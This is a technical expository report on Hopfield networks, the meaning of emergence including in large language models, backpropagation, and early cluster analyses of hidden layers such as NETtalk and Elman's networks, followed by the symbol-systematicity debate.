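Suppose the weights are symmetric, so wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ, and unit i updates. Only the energy terms that contain sᵢ can change, and they add up to −sᵢhᵢ. The input hᵢ stays the same because it depends only on the other units. The unit flips only if its value has the opposite sign to hᵢ, so a flip changes −sᵢhᵢ from +|hᵢ| to −|hᵢ| and lowers the energy by 2|hᵢ|. Because every flip lowers the energy, the network can never return to a state it has left. It has a finite number of states, so it must eventually reach one in which no unit flips.

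Each condition in this proof is necessary. Suppose unit 1 copies unit 2, while unit 2 takes the opposite of unit 1's value. The weights between them are +1 and −1, so they are not symmetric, and if the units update in turn they cycle through all four of their states forever. A single unit with a weight of −1 to itself flips at every update. Two units with a weight of 1 in both directions can also cycle if they update together, since (+1, −1) becomes (−1, +1) and then changes back.

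A network with asymmetric weights is not guaranteed to settle, but it may. Hopfield simulated 30 units with random, asymmetric weights. With one set of weights, all 50 runs ended in one of two or three places. These were usually stable states, but he also saw simple cycles and, in some cases, irregular wandering within a small region.

### Four units

Suppose a network of four units stores the single pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1). The weight is +1 between units 1 and 2 and between units 3 and 4. The other four pairs each have a weight of −1.

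If the network starts in the state (−1, +1, −1, −1), unit 1 is in error. Its input is (1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = +3, so it flips to +1 and completes the pattern. Before the flip, three pairs of units agree with their weights and three conflict with them, so the energy is 0. Afterwards all six pairs agree, and the energy is −6. The energy falls by 6, which is twice the input of 3, as in the proof.

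The order of updates makes no difference here. The inputs to units 2, 3 and 4 in the starting state are +1, −1 and −1, which already match their values, so only unit 1 can flip.

### The overlap

The overlap measures how closely the current state matches a stored pattern:

m = (1/N) Σᵢ ξᵢsᵢ

N is the number of units. Each unit contributes +1 to the sum if it agrees with the pattern and −1 if it doesn't. An overlap of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means that half the units agree, and −1 means that every unit has the opposite value. In the example, the overlap rises from 0.5 to 1.

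If the network stores only one pattern, the overlap determines the energy exactly, because E = N(1 − Nm²)/2. The input to unit i is Nmξᵢ − sᵢ, so the overlap also tells us which units will flip. The 16 states of the four-unit network fall into five groups:

| Overlap | States | Energy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −6 | Stays in the stored pattern |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | Ends in the stored pattern |
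| 0 | 6 | 2 | Ends in the pattern or its mirror image |
| −0.5 | 4 | 0 | Ends in the mirror image |
| −1 | 1 | −6 | Stays in the mirror image |

The mirror image, in which every sign is reversed, is as stable as the stored pattern because the reversal leaves the product sᵢsⱼ unchanged for every pair. When the overlap is 0, the end state depends on which unit updates first. Any other overlap is enough to predict the end state, whichever units are wrong.

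When a network stores several patterns, its state has an overlap with each one, and its energy depends only on the sum of the squared overlaps. A network of 100 units has about 10³⁰ states, but if it stores five patterns, five overlaps determine its energy.

The network can also settle in states that nobody stored. Hopfield stored five patterns in a network of 30 units and ran it from random starting states. About 85% of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, 5% ended very close to one, and 10% ended in stable states with "no obvious meaning". Some unwanted states are mixtures of stored patterns. If each unit takes the majority value among three random patterns, the resulting state has an overlap of about 0.5 with each of them.

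### How many patterns fit

All the patterns share the same weights, so they interfere with one another. Suppose a network of N units is exactly in one of p random patterns. The input to each unit then has a part of size N − 1 with the correct sign, plus interference from the other patterns. The interference is a sum of (p − 1)(N − 1) random +1s and −1s, so its typical size is √((p − 1)(N − 1)). With 100 units and 10 patterns, the correct part is 99 and the typical interference is about 30. The interference is strong enough to flip about one unit in 2,000.

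Hopfield's 0/1 units are more prone to error. For the same numbers, he calculated an error rate of 0.9% per unit, which would leave about 40% of the patterns with no errors. In his simulations, about 60% had none. With five patterns in 100 units, recall was almost always exact. With 15, about half the patterns led to stable states with fewer than five errors, and the rest led to quite different states. He concluded that recall becomes seriously unreliable above about 0.15 patterns per unit.

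Calculating the interference at one unit leaves out feedback. A unit that goes wrong changes the inputs to all the others, and some of those may then go wrong too. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, included this effect using methods from the physics of disordered magnets. They let N grow without limit while the number of patterns per unit, α, stayed fixed. When updates involve no random noise, the overlap with the recalled pattern must satisfy

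m = erf(m/√(2αr))

where erf is a standard S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and r measures interference from the other patterns. If the state had only chance overlaps with those patterns, r would be 1. The solution for m would then shrink gradually as α increased and reach 0 at α = 2/π, or about 0.64. But the errors in the settled state increase its overlaps with the other patterns, which raises r and causes more errors. At α = 0.138, r is about 1.5. Above that value, the equations have no solution except m = 0.

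Recall fails abruptly above 0.138 patterns per unit, or 138 patterns for 1,000 units. At this limit the overlap is still 0.967, so fewer than 2% of the units are wrong. Perfect recall in a network of N units requires fewer than N/(2 ln N) patterns, or about 72 for 1,000 units. Below 0.051 patterns per unit, the stored patterns and their mirror images have the lowest energy of all states. Between 0.051 and 0.138, other states have lower energy, but high energy barriers around the stored patterns keep the network near them.

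The agreement between 0.15 and 0.138 is a little weaker than it looks, because Hopfield used 0/1 units and no more than 100 of them in a network. The calculation also relied on a simplifying assumption that Amit and colleagues knew to be wrong at very low noise. They expected this to make little difference and thought the true limit might be slightly higher.

Recall does not depend much on the exact weights. When Hopfield replaced every weight with its sign, a network of 100 units made about as many errors with nine stored patterns as it had made with 12 under the original weights. Networks in which each pair of units had a connection in only one direction made more errors but still had stable memories. *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties like those of two-state neurons* (Hopfield, 1984) extended the approach to units with a continuous range of activations.

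### Why the overlap works so well

The overlap reduces an activation vector to its position along a single direction, which the designer knows because they chose the stored pattern. Other directions are much less useful. In the four-unit example, as the network recalls its pattern, its overlap with (+1, −1, +1, −1), which it doesn't store, goes from −0.5 to 0, and so does its mean activation. Neither number identifies the final state, since six of the 16 states have a mean of 0 and six have an overlap of 0 with the unstored pattern.

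Someone who didn't know the stored patterns could run the network from many starting points and collect the states where it stops. These would include mirror images and unwanted states, but probably also most of the patterns if there were only a few. This works because the memories are resting states of the network. A hidden layer in a feedforward network has no resting states, because it computes one activation vector for each input and passes it on. When such a layer learns from examples, nobody chooses its patterns, so we don't know in advance which overlaps to compute.

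Some useful statistics can be measured without knowing which patterns a network stores. Hopfield stored 500 patterns in a network of 100 units, too many for any of them to be stable. He could still usually tell familiar starting states from unfamiliar ones by counting how many units flipped early on, because unfamiliar states caused more flips. But the count doesn't identify the pattern, and Hopfield could connect it with familiarity only because he knew which states he had stored.

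### What counts as emergence

Hopfield called the abilities of his network emergent, but people use that word for different things. In *The Science of Emergence*, Suri and McClelland use it broadly, much as Flusberg and McClelland do, for effects that arise from interactions among the parts. One of Suri and McClelland's examples is a train of ants that finds the shorter way around an obstacle because more frequent traffic leaves a stronger scent there. The scent's strength on each path is a coarse-grained variable that predicts the ants' route. *The Science of Emergence* also calls the mind and modern AI systems emergent, but doesn't name a comparable variable for either.

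In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a stricter test, which counts a property of a whole system as weakly emergent if it follows from the rules for the parts and the starting conditions, but can be derived from them only by simulation. ("Strong" emergence would mean that the whole has powers that don't follow from the parts.) Rule 110 passes this test. A general shortcut for predicting whether the sequence 01101001101000 will appear would also determine whether any given Turing machine halts, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that. A Hopfield network with one stored pattern mostly fails the test, because the starting overlap is enough to predict its end state without simulation, unless that overlap is 0.

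Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) take nearly the opposite view in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They argue that a claim of emergence requires coarse-grained variables that describe the system more briefly and still predict its behaviour. Engineers, for example, can use quantities such as pressure and total mass to predict how water flows without following each molecule. On this view the Hopfield network is a clear case of emergence, and content-addressable memory is one of their examples.

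The two views are compatible if a system can be unpredictable in detail and predictable in outline. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this on cellular automata. They grouped cells into blocks and replaced each block with a single symbol. They accepted a coarse-grained rule only if running it on these symbols gave exactly the same result as running the original automaton and then replacing the blocks.

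Rule 146, for instance, produces patterns that look random, but its blocks of three cells follow a very simple rule. If a block counts as "on" only when all three cells are 1, it will be on three steps later only if it and both its neighbours are on now. This is because three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row one step earlier, and therefore from nine 1s three steps earlier, which fill the block and its two neighbours.

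Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained rules for 240 of the 256 automata of this kind, including Rule 110. One of the results for Rule 110 is nearly worthless. The string 01010 can occur in the starting row, but Rule 110 never produces it. Suppose we replace each block of five cells with 1 if it is 01010 and with 0 otherwise. We can then predict perfectly that all the blocks will be 0 after the first coarse-grained step. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that almost every cellular automaton has some exact coarse-grained description at a large enough scale. If so, the mere existence of a predictive variable is weak evidence of emergence. The variable must also predict something we want to explain, as the overlap does for recall.

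### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Research on large language models popularised another meaning of "emergence". In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and the smaller models' results don't predict it. According to Krakauer and colleagues, most of the roughly 100 papers surveyed in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) equate emergence with this kind of sudden appearance. On three-digit addition, for example, models with 6 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters (weights and biases) scored 1%, 8% and 80%.

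In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the choice of metric creates many of these jumps. An addition test usually counts an answer as correct only if every digit is right. Suppose that the answer has four digits and that a model gets each digit right independently with probability q. Its score is then q⁴. Under that assumption, we can work backwards from the scores:

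| Parameters | Whole answers correct | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 32% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

The accuracy per digit shows no late jump. Per tenfold increase in size, it rises faster between the first two models than between the last two. The assumption is crude because carrying links the digits of a sum, so these figures illustrate the argument but don't prove that the models improved in this way. Krakauer and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned how generally the reply applies. A jump in the accuracy of whole answers can also matter in practice, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong.

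Test scores alone don't reveal a coarse-grained variable inside the network, whichever side is right about the curves. Krakauer and colleagues note that a program may fail until its last missing piece is in place and then suddenly work, without anything emerging. They also distinguish systems such as crystals, whose order comes from simple interactions among similar parts, from brains and language models, which take in much structure from their surroundings. If training has in effect programmed an ability into a language model, they see little reason to call that ability emergent. They think a convincing case for emergence must connect the ability to a simpler organisation inside the network.

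Krakauer and colleagues find some evidence of this kind. In unpublished work, Florentin Guth and Brice Ménard studied image networks whose test error falls, rises, then falls again as the networks grow. When the error peaks, the variances along the principal components of the learned weights or features change from an exponential decline to a scale-free one, in which no particular size is typical. Krakauer and colleagues accept this as an emergent capability. They are less sure about a language-model-style network trained on legal moves in Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in its activations, but a later study described it as a large collection of separate rules of thumb. The evidence that the network used the representation to choose moves was also weak.

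## Learned hidden layers and the first cluster analyses, 1986 to 1991

Hopfield could calculate his weights from the patterns he wanted to store, but nobody specifies a hidden layer's patterns in advance. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) showed how to find weights for such a layer by working backwards from the errors at the output units. David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently found variants of the same procedure. Within a year or so, researchers were grouping the activation vectors of trained hidden layers by distance to find out how those layers worked.

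### How backpropagation trains a hidden unit

Backpropagation begins with a forward pass, which computes every unit's activation for one input. The error is half the sum of the squared differences between the output activations and their targets:

E = ½ Σ (aⱼ − tⱼ)²

Here aⱼ is the activation of output unit j and tⱼ is its target. The next step is to calculate how fast E would change if the sum entering a unit rose slightly. This rate is the unit's error signal, δ. For a sigmoid output unit it is

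δⱼ = (aⱼ − tⱼ) × aⱼ(1 − aⱼ)

The second factor is the slope of the sigmoid, which is steepest when the activation is 0.5 and almost flat near 0 and 1.

A hidden unit has no target, so this formula doesn't apply to it. It affects the error only through the units it feeds. Suppose hidden unit i has a weight wⱼᵢ to output unit j. A small rise in the hidden activation changes the sum at unit j by wⱼᵢ times as much, and so changes E by wⱼᵢδⱼ times as much. Adding up these effects over all the output units gives

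δᵢ = aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) × Σⱼ wⱼᵢδⱼ

The same formula then gives the error signals for the layer below, and so on back to the inputs. Each weight changes by the product of the receiving unit's error signal and the sending unit's activation, multiplied by a small negative constant.

For example, a hidden unit might have an activation of 0.6, a weight of 2 to output unit 1 and a weight of −1 to output unit 2. Output unit 1 gives 0.7 and should give 1, so its error signal is −0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 = −0.063. Output unit 2 gives 0.4 and should give 0, so its error signal is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096. The weighted sum is 2(−0.063) − 0.096 = −0.222. Multiplying by 0.6 × 0.4 gives the hidden unit an error signal of −0.053. Because this is negative, the error would fall if the hidden unit were more active, so the procedure raises its weights from active inputs.

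If the two outgoing weights were −2 and 1, the same output errors would give the hidden unit an error signal of +0.053, and the procedure would lower those incoming weights instead. The direction in which a hidden unit changes therefore depends on its outgoing weights, which start as small random numbers. They can't all start equal, because two hidden units with the same connections and weights would always receive the same error signal and stay identical. Chance thus influences which unit does which job, and nothing in the formulas specifies what a unit should stand for.

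The procedure can also get stuck with weights that no small change would improve, even though better ones exist. Rumelhart and colleagues rarely saw this cause much harm, and they saw it only in networks with barely enough connections for the task.

One of their trained networks, with six inputs and two hidden units, is small enough to understand from its weights. Its output should come on if the last three inputs mirror the first three. After 1,425 passes through all 64 input patterns, each hidden unit's weights for mirrored inputs were equal in size and opposite in sign. A symmetric pattern therefore produces a sum of 0 at both hidden units, whose negative biases keep them off, and the output unit's positive bias turns it on. The three pairs of weights have sizes in the ratio 1:2:4, which prevents any asymmetric pattern from cancelling to 0. The two hidden units' weights have opposite signs,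 so an asymmetric pattern always turns on one of the units, which turns off the output. Each hidden unit responds to 28 of the 56 asymmetric patterns, so neither detects asymmetry by itself.

### The family-tree network

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, chose a task closer to everyday knowledge than the symmetry task, which has a neat mathematical solution. He drew two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. Together the trees contain 104 facts about 12 relationships, such as mother, nephew and aunt. The network receives a person and a relationship and should turn on the output unit for each person who fits. Given Colin and "aunt", it should turn on the units for both of Colin's aunts.

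Each person has one input unit and one output unit, so the input code makes every pair of people equally similar. The 24 person inputs feed one group of six hidden units, and the 12 relationship inputs feed another group of six. Both groups feed a central layer of 12 units, followed by a layer of six and then the 24 outputs.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts for 1,500 passes, by which point every correct output unit was above 0.8 and every other output unit was below 0.2. He tested it on the remaining four facts, counting an answer as correct if the right unit was above 0.5 and all the others were below. One run got all four right, and a second run from different random weights got three. Eight answers are not much evidence, but the test was hard because the person in each question had never appeared with the correct answer during training, only with other people. A method that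 relied on direct correlations between input and output units would therefore have favoured the wrong people.

To see how the network did this, Hinton examined the weights from the 24 person inputs to their six hidden units. Only one person input is on at a time, so its weights and the hidden units' biases determine the activation vector for that person. Unit 1 mainly separated English from Italian people. Most of the other units ignored nationality, which gave each English person nearly the same vector as their Italian counterpart. Unit 2 reflected a person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and unit 6 reflected the branch of the family. The input code did not include nationality, generation or branch.

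Hinton suggested how such units could help. If a unit in the central layer comes on when the first person is old and the relationship is between people of the same age, such as "husband", it can support the output units for old people. One unit of this kind helps with many facts, including new ones.

None of the six units encoded a person's sex, which at first surprised him. He thought this was because every relationship in the list already fixes the sex of the answer, since an aunt is always female. One of the six relationship units did nothing but predict the sex of the answer. If the list had included "spouse", the sex of the first person would have mattered, and he expected the network would have been more likely to encode it. The hidden units thus reflected distinctions that helped with this task, not necessarily everything an observer would find important about a person.

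To make the weights easier to read, Hinton shrank every weight by 0.2% after each change, so that only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large. This sometimes led two units to develop similar weights and share a job that one could have done, because two weights of half the size have a smaller sum of squares than a single full-sized one. He also suggested a cautious way of describing a unit, which is to list the people who turn it on rather than claim that its activity means "old".

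### NETtalk

Reading weights this way is much harder in a larger network whose inputs are active in combinations. In 1987 the biophysicist Terrence Sejnowski and the cognitive scientist Charles Rosenberg published *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, which describes NETtalk, a network that converts English spelling into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. NETtalk uses a window of seven letters that moves along the text one letter at a time. It gives the phoneme for the middle letter, using the three letters on each side as context. It needs this context because, for example, "a" is long in "gave" but short in "have".

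Each position in the window has 29 input units, one for each letter and three for punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. The standard network has 80 hidden units and 26 output units, 21 of which describe how the mouth and voice produce a sound. The other five represent stress and syllable boundaries. The network's answer is the phoneme whose code makes the smallest angle with the output vector.

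After 50 passes through 1,024 words transcribed from a child's speech, a network got 95% of the phonemes right. Without further training, it scored 78% on the next 439 words from the same child. Other networks learned the 1,000 most common words in a dictionary. A network with no hidden layer levelled off at 82%, so a weighted sum of the letters is enough for most of the task. A network with 120 hidden units reached 98%, then scored 77% on the full dictionary of 20,012 words and 90% after five training passes through it.

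The network could not have simply stored the dictionary. Random changes of up to 0.5 in every weight had little effect on performance, so Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that each weight needs only about four bits of precision. At four bits per weight, the standard network holds about 80,000 bits, while the dictionary needs nearly 2 million.

About a fifth of the 80 hidden units were highly active for any given input. A few were easy to describe, including one that responded only to vowels, but most were involved in more than one regularity. Labelling individual units would have described only a small part of the layer, so Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed the distances between activation vectors.

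### Hierarchical cluster analysis

Their method, hierarchical cluster analysis, turns a set of vectors into a tree in which similar items share a branch:

1. Keep the trained weights fixed, run the network on many inputs and record the hidden activation vector for each.
2. Average all the vectors that belong to the same item, such as the same word.
3. Compute the distance between every pair of averages.
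4. Merge the nearest pair into a cluster.
5. Compute the distance from the new cluster to everything else, and return to step 4 until only one cluster is left.

Step 5 needs a rule, called the linkage, for measuring the distance between clusters. Average linkage takes the mean of the distances between each member of one cluster and each member of the other. Single linkage takes the smallest of those distances, and complete linkage takes the largest.

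Suppose a layer of two hidden units has these average vectors for four words: dog (0.9, 0.2), cat (0.8, 0.3), eat (0.2, 0.9) and see (0.1, 0.7). The numbers are invented. The straight-line distances are:

| | cat | eat | see |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| cat | | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| eat | | | 0.22 |

Dog and cat are nearest, so they merge at 0.14. Eat and see are the next nearest and merge at 0.22. Average linkage then merges the two remaining clusters at 0.90, the mean of the four distances between their members (0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.81). A drawing of the tree places each join at a height equal to its distance, so the large gap between 0.22 and 0.90 makes the two groups stand out. A person adds the labels "noun" and "verb" after looking at the groups, and the calculation doesn't use them. The procedure produces a tree from any set of vectors, whether or not they form distinct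 groups.

For NETtalk, Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as the letter "p" with the sound /p/. They took a network that had learned the 1,000 common words to 95% accuracy and averaged its hidden vectors for each pairing. They then clustered the 79 averages using straight-line distance and complete linkage. The resulting tree separated vowels from consonants completely. Vowel pairings grouped mainly by letter, while consonant pairings grouped more by the similarity of their sounds.

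Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks started from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, and they could not find units in different networks that did the same job, but the three trees had the same hierarchies and differed only in some details. They concluded that the stable properties of such a network belong to groups of units, and suggested that the same might be true of groups of cells in the brain.

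### Elman's word-prediction network

NETtalk's window limits how far back its context reaches. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) avoided a window by giving the network a memory. After each step, his network copies its hidden activation vector into a set of context units, one for each hidden unit. At the next step, the context units feed the hidden layer along with the new input. The hidden vector therefore depends on the current input and, through repeated copying, on earlier ones.

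Elman first tried a small version on XOR. The input was a stream of 0s and 1s in which every third digit was the XOR of the two before it, and the task was always to predict the next digit. After 600 passes through 3,000 digits, the error was low at the predictable digits. One of the two hidden units was highly active when successive digits were the same, and the other when they alternated. This network received the digits one at a time, whereas both XOR networks with hand-picked weights at the start of this report receive them together.

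For the word-prediction experiment, a program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs. It filled templates such as "human, verb of eating, food". The words had no endings and the sentences ran together without breaks, as in "woman smash plate cat move man break car". Each word had its own input unit, so the input carried no information about the word's meaning or grammar. The network had 31 input units (two of them spare), 150 hidden units, 150 context units and 31 output units. It made six passes through the stream of about 27,000 words.

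The next word is usually uncertain, so Elman compared the outputs with how often each word followed the same sentence beginning. The root-mean-square error was 0.053. The average cosine of the angle between the output vector and the vector of true frequencies was 0.916, where 1 would mean they point in the same direction.

He then froze the weights, ran the words through once more and averaged the hidden vectors for each word. The tree of 29 averages divided into verbs and nouns, with finer groups inside each:

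| Main group | Finer groups |
|---|---|
| Verbs | Always with an object; sometimes with an object; never with an object |
| Animate nouns | Humans; large animals; small animals |
| Inanimate nouns | Breakable things; food; things that can be the subject of a verb such as "move" |

The training task gives a reason for such groups. Words that can precede the same verbs require similar predictions, and a network can easily produce similar outputs from similar hidden vectors. For example, words for large animals appeared before verbs such as "smash" and "eat" in a way that words for small animals did not.

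An average hides how a word's vector varies from sentence to sentence. Tony Plate also warned Elman that averaging could itself create groups. Elman therefore clustered all of the roughly 27,000 individual vectors, which involves more than 360 million distances. No word's vectors fell into another word's branch. Within the branch for "boy", occurrences at the start of a sentence mostly grouped together, as did those at the end, and the branch for "girl" had a similar layout.

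Elman then replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and ran 10,000 new sentences through the network without further training. In the new tree, "zog" had the same relation to the other words that "man" had before. The network had not been trained on "zog", so the word's position must have come largely from the words that preceded it.

These vectors can reflect more than the last word or two. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a network of Elman's design on strings produced by a finite automaton. Their cluster analyses showed that the hidden vectors carried information about the whole path through the automaton when that information helped predict the next symbol.

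### What a cluster tree leaves out

A tree of hidden vectors is built without the weights from the hidden layer to the outputs, so it cannot show how the network uses the groups. Suppose an output unit gives both hidden units in the four-word example a weight of 1 and has a bias of −0.95. Its sum is 0.15 for dog, cat and eat, and −0.15 for see. If it is a threshold unit, it gives the same output for eat as for the two nouns, although the tree puts eat with see. To find out whether NETtalk uses the division between vowels and consonants, a researcher would have to study the outgoing weights, or change the activations along that division and observe the outputs. Sejnowski and Rosenberg damaged their network by changing its weights at random, which doesn't test any particular cluster.

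The tree also shows nothing about single units. If we replace each activation in the four-word example with 1 minus its value, the vectors become (0.1, 0.8), (0.2, 0.7), (0.8, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.3). The distances and the tree stay the same, but hidden unit 1 is now high for verbs instead of nouns. A distance of 0.9 between two clusters could come from one unit whose activation differs by 0.9, or from 81 units that each differ by 0.1. Networks can therefore produce matching trees even when none of their units correspond.

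The choice of linkage can change which items group together. Suppose a single unit has activations of 0.10, 0.30, 0.52 and 0.76 for four items. Every method first joins the items at 0.10 and 0.30. Single linkage then adds the item at 0.52, which is 0.22 from its nearest neighbour in the cluster, and finally the item at 0.76. Complete linkage measures distance to the farthest member of a cluster, so the item at 0.52 is 0.42 from the first cluster but only 0.24 from the item at 0.76. It therefore joins the item at 0.76, forming a second pair.

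The measure of distance matters too. The vector (0.2, 0.1) is much closer to (0.1, 0.2) than to (0.8, 0.4) in a straight line, but it points in exactly the same direction as (0.8, 0.4) and is 37 degrees from (0.1, 0.2). Elman did not name the distance measure or the linkage he used, so readers cannot check how much either choice affected the trees.

Elman acknowledged that clustering also discards the order in which a network passes through its states. A year later, in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991), he described the relationships found by such analyses as "static". The noun "window" is the object in "the boy broke the window" and the subject in "the window broke", but a tree with one average vector per word cannot show that difference. He instead used principal component analysis on a new network trained on sentences with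 relative clauses, and found that its hidden vectors encoded such grammatical relations.

Before making any of these choices, the researcher decides which vectors to average. Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated the word-prediction experiment with 29 words and 150 hidden units. When they averaged the hidden vectors by current word, as Elman had, the tree separated nouns from verbs poorly. The groups were much clearer when they averaged by the word to be predicted, or when they averaged the change each word caused in the hidden vector. Their network predicted less accurately than Elman's, with an error of 0.2 compared with his 0.05. That might explain why averaging by current word worked less well for them than for him, but not why their own trees differed from one another.

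## Whether clusters describe the network or its training data, from 1988

Elman's cluster tree had a branch of nouns and a branch of verbs, although nobody had labelled the words as either for his network. These branches may be categories the network itself uses to help predict the next word, or they may reflect a pattern in the training sentences that would appear in almost any system fitted to them. Philosophers and psychologists first argued about the broader question of whether a network contains anything like a symbol.

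### Units below the level of symbols

A symbol is a token with a meaning, such as the word "coffee" in a logical formula, and rules can copy it, move it and combine it with other symbols. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) argued that hidden units work at a lower level, and he called their activations subsymbols. It takes many subsymbols to fill the role of one symbol, and a network does arithmetic on them instead of manipulating them with rules. A symbolic program may fetch an item from memory in one step, while a network needs many small numerical operations.

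Smolensky accepted that people can also describe a network in terms of symbols and rules, but he expected these descriptions to be only approximate. He compared them to Newton's mechanics, which works well for large objects although quantum mechanics governs their particles. One of his examples was a network that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as whether the current falls if a resistance rises. Its weights favour combinations of changes that the laws of circuits allow. Given unlimited time and a question with a consistent answer, the network settles on the answer that Ohm's law gives, so an observer could describe it as following that law. If time is short or the question contradicts itself, the network's answers depart from the law, and only the numerical description still predicts them.

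### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

The best-known objection appeared the same year. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn started from the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property systematicity. It is easy to explain if a thought has parts, because the same parts can then fill different roles in the same structure.

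Simple networks have trouble with systematicity. If one unit stands for "John loves Mary" and another for "Mary loves John", a network could have the first without the second. If there is one unit for each word, the same three units are on for both thoughts, and nothing shows who loves whom. A designer could add representations with parts and roles, but Fodor and Pylyshyn said that the network would then merely implement a symbol system, much as a chip implements a program. They didn't object to such networks, but they claimed that a network either implements symbols or leaves systematicity unexplained.

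They also thought that introducing subsymbols changed little. A subsymbol still represents something, and symbolic theories of speech and vision had long used features smaller than everyday concepts. In their view, Smolensky's theory had representations as the older theories did, but "slice[d] them thinner".

The philosopher David Chalmers gave two replies in 1990. He first pointed out that if the argument showed that no network could be systematic, it would also rule out networks that implement a symbol system, which Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed are systematic. He then attributed this mistake to their neglect of distributed representation. They had written that the difference between single-unit codes and patterns over many units was usually "of little consequence" for their purposes, but Chalmers thought their argument worked only against single-unit codes.

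Chalmers's second reply was an experiment using a network designed by Jordan Pollack, which compresses a sentence and its grammatical structure into a single activation vector and can rebuild the sentence from that vector. Chalmers trained another network to turn the vector for an active sentence, such as "John loves Michael", into the vector for the passive "Michael is loved by John". It also succeeded on sentences outside its training set. The network changed the whole vector at once, without producing a separate token for "John", whereas a conventional program would take the sentence apart, move the names and put it back together.

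This is good evidence that a vector can have usable structure without containing symbols as separate pieces. But the same year, in response to a similar proposal by Smolensky, Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued that showing a network can be systematic doesn't explain why minds always are. In 1994 Robert Hadley added that the networks of the time had passed only weak tests, since their training had typically shown them each word in every position where it was later tested. Researchers later returned to the question with other ways of building structured vectors and with tests on language models.

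A cluster tree can't settle this dispute, because it may show that the vectors for "John" and "Mary" are close but not whether the network builds its vector for "John loves Mary" from reusable parts. Chalmers's experiment comes closer to settling it, because the second network had to use the structure to get the right answer.

### Clusters as a theory of what a network knows

David Robinson, a neurophysiologist who studied eye movements, concluded in 1992 that single hidden units reveal almost nothing about what a network does. Researchers had trained networks to control eye movements, a task that engineers can describe with fairly simple equations. The hidden units mixed signals about the eyes and the head in proportions that varied from unit to unit. A researcher could not work out the equations by recording from one such unit, or use the equations to predict what that unit would do. Robinson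 expected interpretation to get harder as tasks became more complex, and he recommended studying the brain at higher levels of organisation.

His conclusion is too strong for some small networks, including Hinton's family-tree network, where one unit mainly reflected nationality. It fits NETtalk better, because few of its hidden units had a single role.

Cluster analysis offered a higher level of description. *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation* (Thornton, 1994) quotes the philosopher Andy Clark, who wrote in 1990 that a fully interpreted cluster analysis is "the nearest connectionist analogue to a classical competence theory". A competence theory describes what someone knows, such as the grammar of a language, but not how they apply it. Symbolic researchers usually start with the theory and then write the program, whereas researchers who train a network have a working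 system first and then need to find out what it has learned.

Clark's proposal depends on the clusters showing what the network has learned. That is much less certain if the same clusters can be found without a network.

### Finch and Chater's word counts

Finch and Chater (1992), in *Bootstrapping Syntactic Categories*, looked for word classes in 40 million words from USENET, an early system of online discussion groups. They adapted a test from linguistics that puts two words in the same class if one can replace the other in a sentence. They had no way to judge whether the resulting sentences were good, so they checked whether the two words had appeared in similar contexts.

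They studied the 1,000 most common words. For each one, they counted how often each of the 150 most common words appeared two places before it, immediately before it, immediately after it and two places after it. This gave each word 4 × 150 = 600 counts. They ignored everything else, including spelling, meaning, sentence structure and words further away.

Straight-line distance would have separated common words from rare ones. For example, if three of the counts are 90, 40 and 5 for one word and 9, 4 and 0 for another, the distance between these short lists is about 89, although the two words are used in much the same way. Finch and Chater therefore used Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each count with its position in order of size. Both lists have the same order, so their correlation is 1. Finch and Chater then rescaled the correlations to run from 0 to 1 and used them for a hierarchical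 cluster analysis.

The tree had branches for determiners (words such as "the" and "my"), prepositions, conjunctions, auxiliary verbs and several kinds of noun, adjective and verb. Subject pronouns such as "we" and object pronouns such as "them" had separate branches. Some smaller groups reflected meaning, such as those for countries and computing terms, and "finally" was next to "eventually". After leaving out items with no clear class, such as single letters and "edu", Finch and Chater counted fewer than 5% of the words as misclassified.

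That figure is a little generous, because they named each branch after its most common class and then counted the exceptions. It shows that the branches were mostly uniform, but the researchers had not predicted them. The nearest neighbours of single words were less tidy than the main branches. The closest words to "three" were "four", "five", "six" and "several", followed by "real", "black" and "old". For "south" they were the other three compass points, then "war", "public" and "government".

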